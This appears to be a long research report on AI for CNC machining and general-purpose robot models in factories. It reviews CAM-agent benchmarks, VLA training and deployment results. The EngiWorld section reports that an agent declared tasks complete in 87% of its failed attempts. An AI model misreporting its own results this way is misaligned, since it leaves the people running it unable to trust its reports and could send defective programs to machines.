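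Astra also compares better with MillBill part by part than it does on average. It beat MillBill on 52 of the 99 parts for which both have a score and lost on 42. But it fell below 90% on 18 parts, against five for MillBill, and on one part it got only 1.1% of the surface right. A simulator would be a big help to an agent that usually writes excellent programs but sometimes writes disastrous ones. With the same feedback as MillBill, Astra might well have come first, though the researchers did not test this.

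Comparing the top two rows, removing the language model, including its look-up of machining rules, lowered the score by only about 0.35 percentage points. The model improved the results for 43 parts and worsened them for 23. Most of the decisions that matter for this score therefore came from human-written rules and geometric calculation, although a neural network still recognised the features. The language model might contribute more to things the score leaves out, such as machining time or tool life.

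The score is also a poor measure of whether a part is usable. The wall of the motor opening makes up roughly 6% of the bracket's surface, so a program that cut the opening far too wide and everything else perfectly would score about 94%, but the bracket would be scrap. The drawing allows the opening an error of only 0.025 mm, yet an opening 0.19 mm too wide would lose no points at the 0.1 mm setting, because each side would be off by less than 0.1 mm.

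### Learning toolpaths from examples

MillBill needs no training on machining jobs. In *CNCGEN*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network to produce both the plan and the tool's movements. They generated about 50,000 machining jobs by computer, each with its operations, toolpaths and the metal left after every step.

The network keeps a running estimate of the metal it has already removed, because earlier cuts change later ones. If two pockets overlap, for example, cutting one removes some of the metal in the other. The researchers tested how much the estimate matters by hiding it from the part of the network that draws toolpaths. The network still got the whole sequence of operations right in 82.6% of jobs, compared with 82.9% before. But its score for removing the right metal, with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.90 to 0.31, and a reviewer who checked only the list of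 operations would have seen almost no sign of this.

Zhou and colleagues had trained the network only on generated parts. They then tried it on 800 jobs from real mills, which experts had selected from more than 2,000. The network left 18.5% of the metal that it should have removed on these jobs, compared with 4.3% on generated parts. The remaining errors were in places such as narrow chamfers, slanted surfaces and pockets that contain several features.

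The jobs were real, but the researchers scored the network's toolpaths on a computer, using a grid with 4 mm cells. Each cell is 160 times as wide as the tolerance range on the bracket's opening, so the grid is too coarse to show most errors that would concern a machinist.

### Agents that operate CAM software

In October, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) reported much worse results in *EngiWorld*. Their benchmark has 1,301 tasks in 26 professional programs, for work ranging from CAD and CAM to circuit boards and buildings. They ran seven models on a sample of 306 tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100. Every model did worst on CAM. The highest score on the 16 CAM tasks was 12.5, equivalent to completing two of them, and two models scored zero.

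The tests differ in what the model has to do. In EngiWorld, an agent has to work out for itself how to operate SolidCAM, a commercial package, or the CAM functions of FreeCAD. In MillBill, ordinary code operates FreeCAD, and the language model only makes choices such as which tool to use and how deep to cut.

In nearly half of the EngiWorld sample, agents worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, and every model did worse this way than by typing commands. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 48.3 with commands and 2.0 with a mouse and keyboard. In more than half of the failures on mouse-and-keyboard tasks, the agent ran out of turns.

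Scoring accounts for another part of the gap. On most EngiWorld tasks, one failed requirement means a score of zero, whereas MillBill's measure gives credit for every patch of surface that comes out right. If a part passed only when 100.0% of its surface, to one decimal place, was within 0.1 mm, one of MillBill's 100 parts would have passed, and 29 of the GPT-6 Astra agent's 99. This rule is too harsh, because some designs have sharp inner corners that no round cutter can make. But a shop's standard is closer to all-or-nothing than to an average, because an inspector rejects a whole bracket for one bad hole.

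EngiWorld also tested older models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5) than MillBill did (GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5). The two studies share no tasks, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference in results is due to improvements in the models.

The worst results in EngiWorld were on tasks that required several programs in sequence, where only 6 of 168 attempts succeeded. None of these tasks included CAM software, but getting a part from CAD through CAM to a machine poses a similar problem, since each program has to accept the previous one's output. In one attempt, a drawing lost its scale when the agent imported it into the next program.

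Four of the tasks asked for an enclosure for a circuit board, and each came in two versions. Comparing the versions helps to explain the failures. The first required the agent to use four programs in a fixed order and produce 18 files, including reports and a log. The second allowed any software and asked for a single STEP file. All 28 attempts at the first version failed, while 13 of the 28 attempts at the second succeeded. The agents could therefore often design the enclosure, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the handoffs between programs were the main obstacle.

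The comparison does not isolate the effect of the handoffs, however, because the prescribed version also required much more paperwork. One attempt failed because its log was 478 bytes long and the minimum was 500. Another agent produced all 18 files but gave a column the wrong name. Such failures are weak evidence of whether a model understands machining. They still matter in practice, because a controller will not correct a program that calls for tool 3 when it should call for tool 4.

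More worryingly, agents often failed to notice their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol declared the task complete in 87% of its failed attempts. A company that let such an agent send programs straight to a mill would need a separate check like MillBill's simulator, because the agent's own report would not be reliable enough.

### From simulated cutting to metal

Instructions that do well in simulation can still produce a bad part. MillBill plans set-ups by what the cutters can reach. It does not check whether a vice can hold the block in the planned position, whether the cutter or its holder would hit the clamps, or whether the job stays within the machine's range of movement. Six of the 100 test parts were longer than a typical machine of this kind can handle. The simulator also leaves out thread cutting, so it would not verify the four threaded holes for the bracket's motor screws.

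The simulated cutter is perfectly stiff and never gets blunt, but a real one bends under load, and thin parts bend away from it. Vibration, which machinists call chatter, leaves ripples on the surface. As the tool wears, the same program produces slightly different parts. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* adds servo lag, in which the machine's axes trail behind their commands, and spindle runout, a wobble in the rotating tool. Each effect may be tiny, but the tolerance on the bracket's opening is tight enough that it could matter.

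*Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* shows how these effects add up in 16 titanium rotor blades, each about 76 mm long, machined with toolpaths from a conventional CAM package. The researchers scanned every blade and compared it with the design at 30 points. They also simulated how far the blade would bend and how closely the machine would follow its program. The simulation predicted the most bending at the tip and the leading edge, where the scans also showed large errors. The researchers do not claim a point-by-point match, and they treat the simulation as a guide to where and in which direction to correct. They treated errors that grew from one blade to the next as a sign of tool wear, which a simulation of a single part cannot show.

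Their AI system combined the scans and simulations to suggest changes to toolpaths, speeds and tool offsets. In simulation, these changes reduced the largest errors from around 0.25 mm to about 0.025 mm over most of the blade, but the researchers did not machine another blade to confirm this. A thin titanium blade bends much more easily than a solid aluminium bracket, so the errors on the bracket would probably be smaller. But the blade's starting error was more than twice MillBill's 0.1 mm tolerance, and MillBill's simulator does not calculate bending, so it would have missed this error.

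None of these three studies tested an AI-written program by cutting metal. MillBill and CNCGEN used only simulation, and the blades were made with conventional programs. The published percentages therefore measure how well a program describes the right cuts, not how often the first real part would pass inspection, which also depends on the machine, the clamping and the person who sets up the job.

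### What machine shops can buy

Commercial AI for CAM is further along than commercial AI for generating shapes. The British company CloudNC sells CAM Assist, an add-on that proposes machining strategies and toolpaths inside a shop's existing CAM software. In September 2025, CloudNC's *CAM Assist now used by over 1,000 machine shops globally* advertised that the add-on could complete up to 80% of a CAM program in minutes. Siemens, which has integrated CAM Assist into its NX CAM software, says it cuts programming from hours to minutes. It works for three-axis machines and for "3+2-axis" machines, which tilt the part or the tool to a fixed angle before cutting. By November 2026, CloudNC had released version 2.5 and listed editions for five CAM packages.

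These figures come from the sellers, and "up to 80%" is a maximum, so the average may be much lower. If the other 20% includes the tight motor opening and the clamping, the programmer still has the hardest part of the job. The number of customers shows that many shops find the product worth trying, but not how many of its toolpaths they use unchanged.

CAM Assist keeps a person in charge of the program. Cutting Tool Engineering's *AI solution accelerates CAM programming* describes how the approved strategies go back to the shop's usual CAM package, which generates and verifies the code. So the programmer reviews the choice of operations before any G-code exists, when a mistake such as a missing boring pass is still easy to spot. Siemens offers a separate add-on, SenseNC, to deal with chatter, tool wear and tool breakage.

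## How do general-purpose robot models work, and what can they do in tests?

Even when the mill has a perfect program, a person or a machine still has to load, turn and deburr the bracket. General-purpose robot models could take over this work. As of late 2026, they can learn some simple handling jobs from about an hour of robot data, and in one developer's own tests they succeeded at several of these jobs 99% of the time. Results are much worse when the objects or surroundings are new. In a test published in September 2026, robots in 30 unfamiliar homes succeeded in 56% of their attempts at tidying, making beds and folding towels.

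### How a VLA controls a robot

A VLA works in a short loop, which *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes for a model from Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company. Suppose a two-armed robot has to pick up a bracket.

1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, usually including one in front and one on each wrist. It can also use earlier frames, taken a second apart, along with the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction in words.
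2. It produces an action chunk, a list of the next 50 positions for the joints. Most of the company's robots take 50 positions a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement.
3. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 positions, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.
4. The model looks at new images and produces a new chunk, which replaces the rest of the old one.

If the bracket slips, the robot can respond in the next chunk. Chunks are a compromise between reaction time and computing time. π0.7 has about five billion parameters and takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to compute a chunk. A robot that moves through 50 positions a second needs a new position every 20 milliseconds, so the model could not compute them one at a time. The arms keep following the old chunk while the model computes the next.

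The model has two main parts. The larger is a vision-language model, which had already learned from images and text to recognise objects and interpret instructions. The smaller, called the action expert, produces the movements. It does this much as an image generator makes a picture, by starting from random numbers and refining them in a few steps. Sa, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, give the usual training rule, which is called flow matching. Training mixes a chunk A from a human demonstration with a chunk of random noise N, in a proportion s between 0 and 1:

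x = (1 − s)N + sA

The network receives the mixture x, the value of s, the images and the instruction, and it outputs a direction v. Training adjusts the network to make this error small:

‖v − (A − N)‖²

This teaches the network which direction leads from noise to a movement a person would have made. To generate a movement, π0.7 starts from noise and takes five steps, each in the direction the network gives.

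Flow matching helps when there is more than one good movement. If half the demonstrators reached around a clamp on the left and half on the right, a network that predicted their average would drive the arm into the clamp. With flow matching, the model can generate a path around one side.

For a longer job, a second model can break the instruction into steps such as "open the fridge door". A third can generate an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which the VLA uses as a target. The image can specify details that are hard to put into words, such as where the gripper should hold the handle.

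### Why robot data is scarce

Language models learned from text and code that people had already put online. Software can also generate training data for AI that works through design software, as Autodesk's researchers did with their million CAD programs. No comparable collection of robot movements exists. A person usually has to steer a real robot through a task in real time to record its movements, and the recording fits that robot's arms better than another's.

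*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VLA, a model trained on about 20,000 hours of such recordings from nine kinds of two-armed robot. One operator working 2,000 hours a year would need ten years to produce them. As the researchers increased the training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, success kept rising with no sign of levelling off, so more recordings would probably have helped.

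Developers therefore pretrain their models on a mixture of data before teaching them particular jobs. Physical Intelligence combined demonstrations on many robots with the robots' own past attempts, videos filmed from a person's point of view, and images and text from the web. The robotics company Generalist used no robot data to pretrain its GEN-1 model. It collected more than half a million hours of data from people who wore inexpensive devices during everyday activities. The model learned to control a robot only after pretraining.

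Data from people is much easier to collect in bulk than data from robots. The humanoid maker Figure says its data set, Index, grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. At that rate, Figure would collect half a million hours in ten days. But human hands differ from robot grippers, and videos contain no commands for a robot's joints, so the model still needs some robot data to connect human actions to robot movements.

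Another problem is that recordings include clumsy and failed attempts. Ai and colleagues kept these in the training data but labelled them with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the model is used, the prompt asks for quality 5 and no mistakes. To test the labels, the researchers trained eight versions of the model on laundry recordings of varying quality. Performance kept improving as they added worse recordings with labels, but without labels the extra data could make the model worse.

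### Learning a particular job

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the job they want done. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its newest models to outside developers. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a cycle that worked across very different jobs, in which the developer records demonstrations, trains the model, tests it on the robot and uses the failures to decide what to record next.

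One of the jobs was deburring. Almond, which builds a two-armed robot called Axol, went through this cycle for four days and then filmed Axol deburring spacers for use in its own assembly. The film is evidence that a robot model can learn one of the manual steps in making the bracket, but it doesn't show how many spacers would pass inspection.

A model that only imitates people will struggle to outperform them. Reinforcement learning can overcome this limit. The robot attempts the job many times, a person or a program scores the results, and training makes the movements that led to success more likely. Sa and colleagues regard this kind of practice as the main way to make robots succeed more often and work faster than demonstrations alone allow.

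Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models to make espresso, fold cardboard boxes and fold laundry. The company then included recordings of the specialists at work in π0.7's training data. π0.7 roughly matched all of them without further training on any one job, and it folded boxes and difficult laundry items faster than the specialists.

### π0.7 on new tasks and a new robot

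Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data. They report success rates of 60–80% on new tasks, and on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them.

Most of the tests took place in kitchens and bedrooms or used household objects. The researchers varied the rooms, the wording of instructions, the tasks and the robots. For example, they asked the model to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task they had not recorded any robot doing. The model needed a person to talk it through the steps. The researchers then trained a second model on those spoken instructions so that it could give them instead, and the robot could do the job without a person's help.

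In the test most relevant to manufacturing, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. The company had collected its shirt-folding data mainly on smaller, lighter arms and none of it on the UR5e pair. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten of the company's most experienced operators, who steered the same arms remotely. If skills carry over like this, a factory could collect demonstrations on cheap arms and use them to train a model that controls industrial ones.

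The human result is a low standard, however. The operators had never folded a shirt with those arms, had no practice beforehand and made only three attempts each. They would presumably have done much better with their own hands. The scoring also allowed each fold's edge to be up to five inches (127 mm) out of place, more than the length of the bracket.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the training data is so large that it may contain similar movements under other labels, so it is also hard to tell how new the "new" tasks were. This uncertainty matters less to a factory owner, who only needs the robot to do the job, but it makes the 60–80% range a poor guide to jobs such as clamping a metal block, which may have little in common with the training data.

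### GEN-1 and the 99% result

Generalist released GEN-1 in April 2026. With about an hour of robot data for each task, it raised average success to 99%, from 64% for the company's previous model, GEN-0. The averages match the three tasks for which Generalist published a comparison:

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 | GEN-1's unbroken run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% | more than 200 |
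| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% | more than 200 |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% | more than 100 |

In other runs without human intervention, GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts, packed blocks more than 1,800 times and sorted car parts into kits for over an hour.

Generalist does not say how many trials produced the percentages or how much the objects and their positions varied. The unbroken runs are a rough check on the percentages. A robot that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 attempts without a failure, so the phone run alone cannot establish a 99% success rate. The run of 1,800 blocks is much stronger evidence for the block task. But the company chose which runs to show, and a run can continue without intervention even if some results are poor.

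An hour of robot data is impressively little, because the model has to learn both the task and the robot from it. For a shop making twenty brackets, it would also be far more practical than weeks of programming. But the model has already had half a million hours of pretraining, and somebody still has to set up the robot, collect the data and test the result. Generalist acknowledges that its model fell short of a 99% success rate on some tasks, and that some jobs need a higher one.

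A successor, GEN-1.5, followed in August. According to 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, a person can show it a task once, for 3 to 12 seconds, using a pair of hand-held grippers. The model then attempts the task with the objects in new positions, without further training. In one demonstration, a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush was given a banana instead of the brush and used it to sweep. Generalist compares the short demonstration to a reminder of something the model can almost do already. A model with no experience of vices would probably need more than one short demonstration to learn to load one.

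### Unfamiliar places and outside tests

The largest problem Rivière and Denain identified in their February 2026 review was transfer, which means performing well on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Most demonstrations they examined involved robots trained for one task in one setting. In September, Figure tested transfer with its Helix 2.5 model by renting 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sending in humanoid robots without collecting any data there first.

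The robots completed 56% of the trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*), or 237 of 420 (凤凰网, 2026, *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*). A robot had to finish the whole task, such as putting away all 13 to 15 toys in a living room, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. An otherwise identical model without pretraining on human data succeeded in only 9% of trials.

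The homes and objects were new to the model, but Figure had already trained it to tidy, make beds and fold towels elsewhere. For the bracket, the equivalent would be a robot that had learned to load vices in one workshop and then had to load them in another. A factory can make this easier by keeping the lighting, tables and trays the same, which is not possible in someone's home.

Wu and colleagues found much lower success rates in a test of older models. The test covered 100 tabletop tasks on four kinds of robot, with 22,500 attempts in total. Each model first received 130 demonstrations per task on each kind of robot. LingBot-VLA completed 16.9% of its attempts, π0.5 completed 13.0% and GR00T N1.6, from the chip company Nvidia, completed 7.3%. LingBot-VLA's average score for partial progress was 35%, so the robots often completed part of a task.

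These results suggest that a model's performance on its developer's three best tasks is a poor guide to its performance on the next hundred. They do not contradict GEN-1's 99%, because the models and tasks were different, and π0.5 is two generations older than π0.7. The test dates from January 2026, and newer models might do much better on the same tasks.

Developers, including Wu and colleagues, who built LingBot-VLA, ran all of these tests on their own models. Outside testing is expensive because it needs real robots and someone to reset the scene after each attempt. A project called RoboArena spreads the work among volunteers, who compare two models at a time. But *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports signs of manipulation there too, including teams that volunteer as assessors and then often leave their assigned evaluations unfinished.

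### Five industrial tasks

Rivière and Denain rated robots on five industrial tasks, using a scale that runs from early research to limited laboratory results, validated laboratory results, pilots and full production. The last column below gives ratings based on their definitions and the later evidence.

| Task | February 2026 | Main limitation then | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A person drove the screws, and the robot handled one kind of plank | Still early research, though robots now align whole products |
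| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in the lab | Robots had used only connectors that were easy to reach | No change |
| Inserting small objects precisely | Significant limits in the lab | No robot had shown that it could handle new keys, locks or cases | Same rating, with better reliability on practised objects |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in the lab | The robot was about four times slower than a worker | No change |
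| Picking items of varying weight and fragility | Production | The robots could move only within a small area | Still in production |

The February evidence is still the best guide to cables, packages and picking. In it, a robot inserted four kinds of rigid connector every time but took 27 seconds for each. Working inside a PC is harder because space is tight and the cables bend. Picking is the most advanced, partly because a warehouse can arrange its shelves and containers around the robot.

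GEN-1's phone packing shows that a robot can be accurate and reliable with a product it has practised on. But Rivière and Denain's small-object task requires keys or cards that the robot has not handled before, and Generalist published no such test for GEN-1.

The most detailed new evidence comes from furniture assembly. In *Furniture VLA*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 to assemble an IKEA side table, a shelf and a chair with two robot arms. They replaced the screws with magnets that pull parts together from about 1 cm apart, so the robot had to align the parts but didn't have to use a screwdriver. All the parts started within 3 cm of a standard position.

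The researchers split each assembly into four to seven steps. The model outputs both movements and an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much of the current step it has completed. When the estimate passes 0.95, the system gives the model the next instruction. Each step ends after the arms have let go and moved back, because a small error in that position is less likely to disturb the next step.

Most of the tests were in simulation, with 100 runs per product. The system completed the table in 98% of runs, the shelf in 85% and the chair in 56%, for an average of 80%. The same model without the separate steps averaged 48%. The researchers tested only the table and the chair on real robots, with 15 runs each. The system completed the table 11 times and the chair six times.

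Adding simulated demonstrations to the real ones raised the table's result to 14 out of 15. This is encouraging because simulated data is easy to produce, but the gain is only three runs. The chair's result is just as uncertain, since six successes in 15 runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 16% to 68%.

Ma and colleagues also tried using a language model to supervise the VLA in simulation. GPT-6 Astra looked at images once a second and judged whether the robot had finished the current step. Average success fell to 6%. Anthropic got better results when it tested language models as supervisors. The combined system still did worse than the VLA alone, but the best supervisors closed most of the gap and helped on tasks the VLA could not do by itself. A language model that can plan the machining of a bracket may therefore not be good at supervising the robot that loads the block.

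### Why robots fail at longer jobs

Small failure rates add up over a long job. Suppose that loading, turning and deburring a bracket takes ten steps, each of which succeeds 99% of the time, and that failures are independent. The chance of completing all ten is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

That is about 90%, so a robot would fail on about two of the twenty brackets. At 95% per step, the success rate for the whole job drops to 60%. To complete 99% of the brackets, the robot would need to succeed at 99.9% of the steps.

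The side table fits this pattern well. When Ma and colleagues tested its four steps separately on the real robot, each succeeded at least 93% of the time. At 93% per step, the robot would be expected to complete the whole table about 75% of the time, and it did so 73% of the time.

A small error in one step can make an error in the next more likely. If a gripper closes on a bracket slightly off-centre, the bracket hangs at an angle. The camera images then look less like those in the demonstrations, so the model's next movement may be worse. Robotics researchers usually mean this when they refer to compounding error. Models trained by imitation are particularly prone to it because good demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from a bad position.

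A robot that fixes its errors can do better than the multiplication suggests. In the furniture tests, the robot sometimes reopened its gripper and took a better hold, which Ma and colleagues attribute to similar corrections in the demonstrations. GEN-1 could put down a washer that had slipped and pick it up again, or adjust it with its other hand.

**Contact and force.** Of the 300 simulated furniture runs, 61 failed, 35 because of bad grasps and 16 because of misaligned parts. When the researchers required parts to be within a quarter of the original distance, or 2.5 mm for small parts, average success fell from 80% to 18%. The tolerance range on the bracket's motor opening is only 0.025 mm, a hundredth of that. The opening helps to guide the ring, so the robot would not have to position the motor that precisely, but it would have to respond if the ring jammed.

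Many robots have to judge contact from images alone, where a person would feel it. This works better than some experts expected. The designer of the humanoid test described in Scientific American had thought that turning a key would require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence managed it with cameras and more demonstrations. However, the company's success rate averaged only around 52% across its attempts at the tests, according to Rivière and Denain.

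Clamping the bracket's block could be harder to judge by eye. A metal chip under one corner might tilt it by a fraction of a millimetre, too little to notice in an image but enough to spoil the part. Touch sensors might help. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model that uses fingertip sensors as well as cameras.

A robot's own arms often hide the parts it is working on, so Ma and colleagues placed an extra camera behind the work area. When they removed it in simulation, the average success rate fell from 80% to 45%. Figure puts cameras in the robot's palms to address the same problem. In a workshop, the vice, the machine's walls and cutting fluid would also block the cameras' view.

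Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. GEN-1 has come closer to human speed on some jobs. It folds a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for earlier models, and it can work faster than the demonstrations it learned from.

Slow robots can still be useful because they can work longer hours. A robot that takes three times as long as a person to do a task but runs for 20 hours a day does nearly seven hours' worth of human work. If it takes ten times as long, it does only two. Both figures hold only if the robot can run unattended, and a robot that fails on one bracket in ten would need someone nearby all night.

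## Are general-purpose robots doing production work in factories?

A few general-purpose robots do production work in factories, but most of the evidence comes from pilots and short runs. Makers sold about 7,000 humanoid robots for professional use in 2025, while factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots. The best-documented paid work by robots running vision-language-action models (VLAs) is in warehouses, where people still step in when a robot gets stuck. Poor reliability is a major obstacle. On a fast production line, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time still fails about ten times a shift.

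### Robots built and robots shipped

Companies announce several kinds of robot numbers that are easy to confuse. A production line's capacity is how many robots it could build. Shipments count all the robots that left the maker, including those that didn't go to factories. Pilot figures count the few robots a customer is trying out to see whether they can do a job. The most useful number for judging whether AI control of manufacturing will come through robots would be how many do paid work without routine help from a person, but companies rarely publish it.

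Tesla has not yet shipped its humanoid robot, Optimus, to customers. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports that Elon Musk announced "early production" in October. Tesla had installed most of a line that could build a million robots a year, though Musk expected it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate. Customer shipments should start in 2027, with industrial jobs first. A million a year would be more than the number of industrial robots that factories worldwide installed in 2025, but the line's capacity is not evidence of what the robots can do.

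The International Federation of Robotics began counting humanoids only in 2026. It found that about 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of these robots were not doing productive work. Research institutions had bought some, and companies were using others to generate training data. Carmakers, among the main early users, had single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants.

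The federation's release, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), adds that most uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely. It also says humanoids lack a strong business case, particularly in industry. The count includes only humanoids taller than 140 cm and comes from a sample of suppliers, so the true total could be higher.

Shipments have grown quickly since then. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites estimates from the market research firm Counterpoint of more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year so far. The Chinese company AGIBOT shipped the most that quarter, about 4,600 robots, or 28.8% of the total. However, most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues. To reach Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 for the year, companies would have to ship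 about 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third.

AGIBOT has also proposed a way to measure how much productive work its robots do, according to The CODEW's *Autonomous & Robotics Watch* (2026). This measure could be more informative than shipment counts, especially if customers or outside testers could check it.

### The five million robots already in factories

Humanoids are a tiny addition to the robots already in factories. Five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed 354,000 that year, 59% of installations worldwide. The federation expects annual global installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

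In 2025, factories installed about 86 industrial robots for every humanoid sold. Even if all 38,000 humanoids from the first nine months of 2026 had gone to factories, they would equal less than 1% of the existing stock of industrial robots.

This comparison misses some AI-controlled robots because a general-purpose model does not need a humanoid body. For example, π0.7 folded shirts with two ordinary industrial arms. The federation classifies robots by application, industry and type, so its statistics don't distinguish an arm that runs a VLA from one that repeats a script. The number of factory arms under AI control is therefore unknown.

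### Factory jobs and pilots

Figure has one of the longest records of using humanoid robots for factory work. Its robots loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In November 2025, Figure reported that they had loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, an average of about 72 an hour. This was real production work, but a small amount of it, since one full-time worker puts in 1,250 hours in seven or eight months.

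In December 2025, the Chinese battery maker CATL announced that humanoid robots were plugging connectors into battery packs on a production line in Luoyang. It reported a 99% success rate and said the robots worked almost as fast as skilled workers. Inserting connectors is harder than moving boxes because the robot has to align two parts precisely and push them together.

Xiaomi reported a weaker result in March 2026. Its humanoids fitted nuts in its car factory for three hours on their own and succeeded about 90% of the time. All three companies measured their own results, and Xiaomi's three-hour run is too short to show how a robot would perform over weeks of shifts.

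Other projects are at an earlier stage. Agility Robotics has a commercial contract to put its humanoid, Digit, in a Kansas factory of the farm-equipment maker AGCO starting in 2027. HumanoidMegaHub also lists an Audi pilot and a new Swiss humanoid called AIR, which the site credits with 98% reliability in factory deployments. People can steer AIR remotely, so that figure may include human help. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reports that Digit is also due for testing in aircraft inspections at a US Air Force base under an 18-month contract, but that is maintenance rather than manufacturing.

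### Two weeks at a Siemens factory

The most detailed account of a VLA in a factory is *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026). It describes an attempt, which went badly, to teach a robot one packing job at a Siemens plant in Erlangen, Germany. The robot had to take a transparent bag from a pile and put it next to the product in a cardboard package. Each bag held a manual and a connector cable. Nothing could stick up above the product, or the package would not close flat.

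The team fine-tuned π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, to control two industrial arms. They made the workplace as predictable as they could by adding lights and fixing the box and the bin in place.

The team started with a copy of the workstation in a Siemens lab, where operators recorded about 900 demonstrations by steering the arms remotely. They soon had to give up two movements that people normally use for this job. People shake the bag to settle its contents at the bottom, but repeated shaking is hard for a VLA that has no memory of what it has just done. People also curl the bag to fit the space, which was too difficult to demonstrate by remote control. In the team's simpler method, one arm grips an empty part of the bag, lifts the bag so that the contents sink, and puts it into the package. The other arm pushes in anything that sticks out and presses the bag flat.

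The team then had about two weeks in the factory. They made the job harder in three rounds:

- **Easy bags:** 693 demonstrations with fewer bags in the bin. The contents had settled to one side, and the robot could grip every bag where it lay.
- **Awkward positions:** 199 demonstrations in which the robot might have to move a bag before gripping it.
- **Production conditions:** 1,401 demonstrations with dense piles of scrambled bags.

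They added 242 demonstrations of recovery from mistakes, such as picking up two bags at once. This brought the total to 2,535, or about ten hours of data. After each round, they retrained and tested the model, which had to succeed at least 70% of the time before they went on to the next round.

In the final evaluation, the robot had to empty a bin of 30 bags in each of three trials, with a limit of one minute per bag. After every attempt, the bag was removed from the workspace, whether or not the robot had packed it correctly. The first trial used bags with settled contents, and the other two matched production conditions.

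The final success rates "did not meet expectations", and Zhu and colleagues do not publish them, but their breakdown of failures allows an estimate. Some types of error occurred in 7.7% of a trial's failed attempts and others in 23%, which fits one and three out of 13. If 13 of about 30 attempts failed in each of the two harder trials, the robot succeeded about 57% of the time. At one package a minute, that would mean about 200 failures in an eight-hour shift.

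In 65% of the failed attempts, part of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. The robot picked up several bags in 23%, didn't push the bag fully into the package in 15%, and had a poor or failed grasp in 15%. Some attempts included more than one of these errors.

Many failures happened because the cameras had a poor view of the bag or the package. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the second arm's wrist camera for another angle. They also doubt that their recovery demonstrations were realistic, because an operator steered the robot into each bad position on purpose and the model may get into different ones by itself. Letting the model work until it fails and then having a person take over would produce better examples.

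The study covers only one task and a short period on site, and newer models might do better. But the conditions were favorable in some ways, since the team had about ten times as much robot data as GEN-1 needed for each job in its developer's 99% result, and the box never moved. Loose cables in a slippery transparent bag seem much harder to handle than the boxes and phones in GEN-1's tests.

### Paid work in warehouses

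Warehouse robots pick, pack and move finished goods. Their performance is useful evidence about reliability, but warehouse work is not manufacturing, and mistakes in it are often easier to fix. A robot that drops a shoebox can usually pick it up again, whereas a badly clamped metal block may end up as scrap.

Nomagic, a Polish-American company, has deployed a VLA in the warehouses of the Swiss online retailer Brack.Alltron. Older software already ran the robots there, and Nomagic used the VLA for common situations in which they got stuck and needed help. The company says this roughly halved the interventions caused by the robots (Kahn, 2026, *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*). Without the starting rate, we can't tell whether a robot now needs help once an hour or once a week. The retailer's founder says the robots can run autonomous shifts at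 night and on Sundays, which suggests that they need help fairly rarely.

Nomagic acknowledges that its vision-language-action (VLA) model does not reach 99.9% success by itself. The robots' reliability also depends on the older software, which checks for errors and enforces safety limits.

Physical Intelligence (2026) published results from two companies that use its π0.6 model. Ultra's robots pack online orders in US warehouses, and one worked a full shift at "96.4% autonomy". Ultra does not define the term. It could mean that a remote helper controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift, or that about one in 28 orders needed help. Either way, the robot did paid work with routine human help. One person could help many such robots, though, as long as they did not all get stuck at the same time.

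The other company, Weave, folds laundry for customers of a San Francisco laundromat, also with remote helpers. Adding Weave's own recordings to the model's pretraining data halved the interventions per load, so work for paying customers also produces data that makes the next model more reliable.

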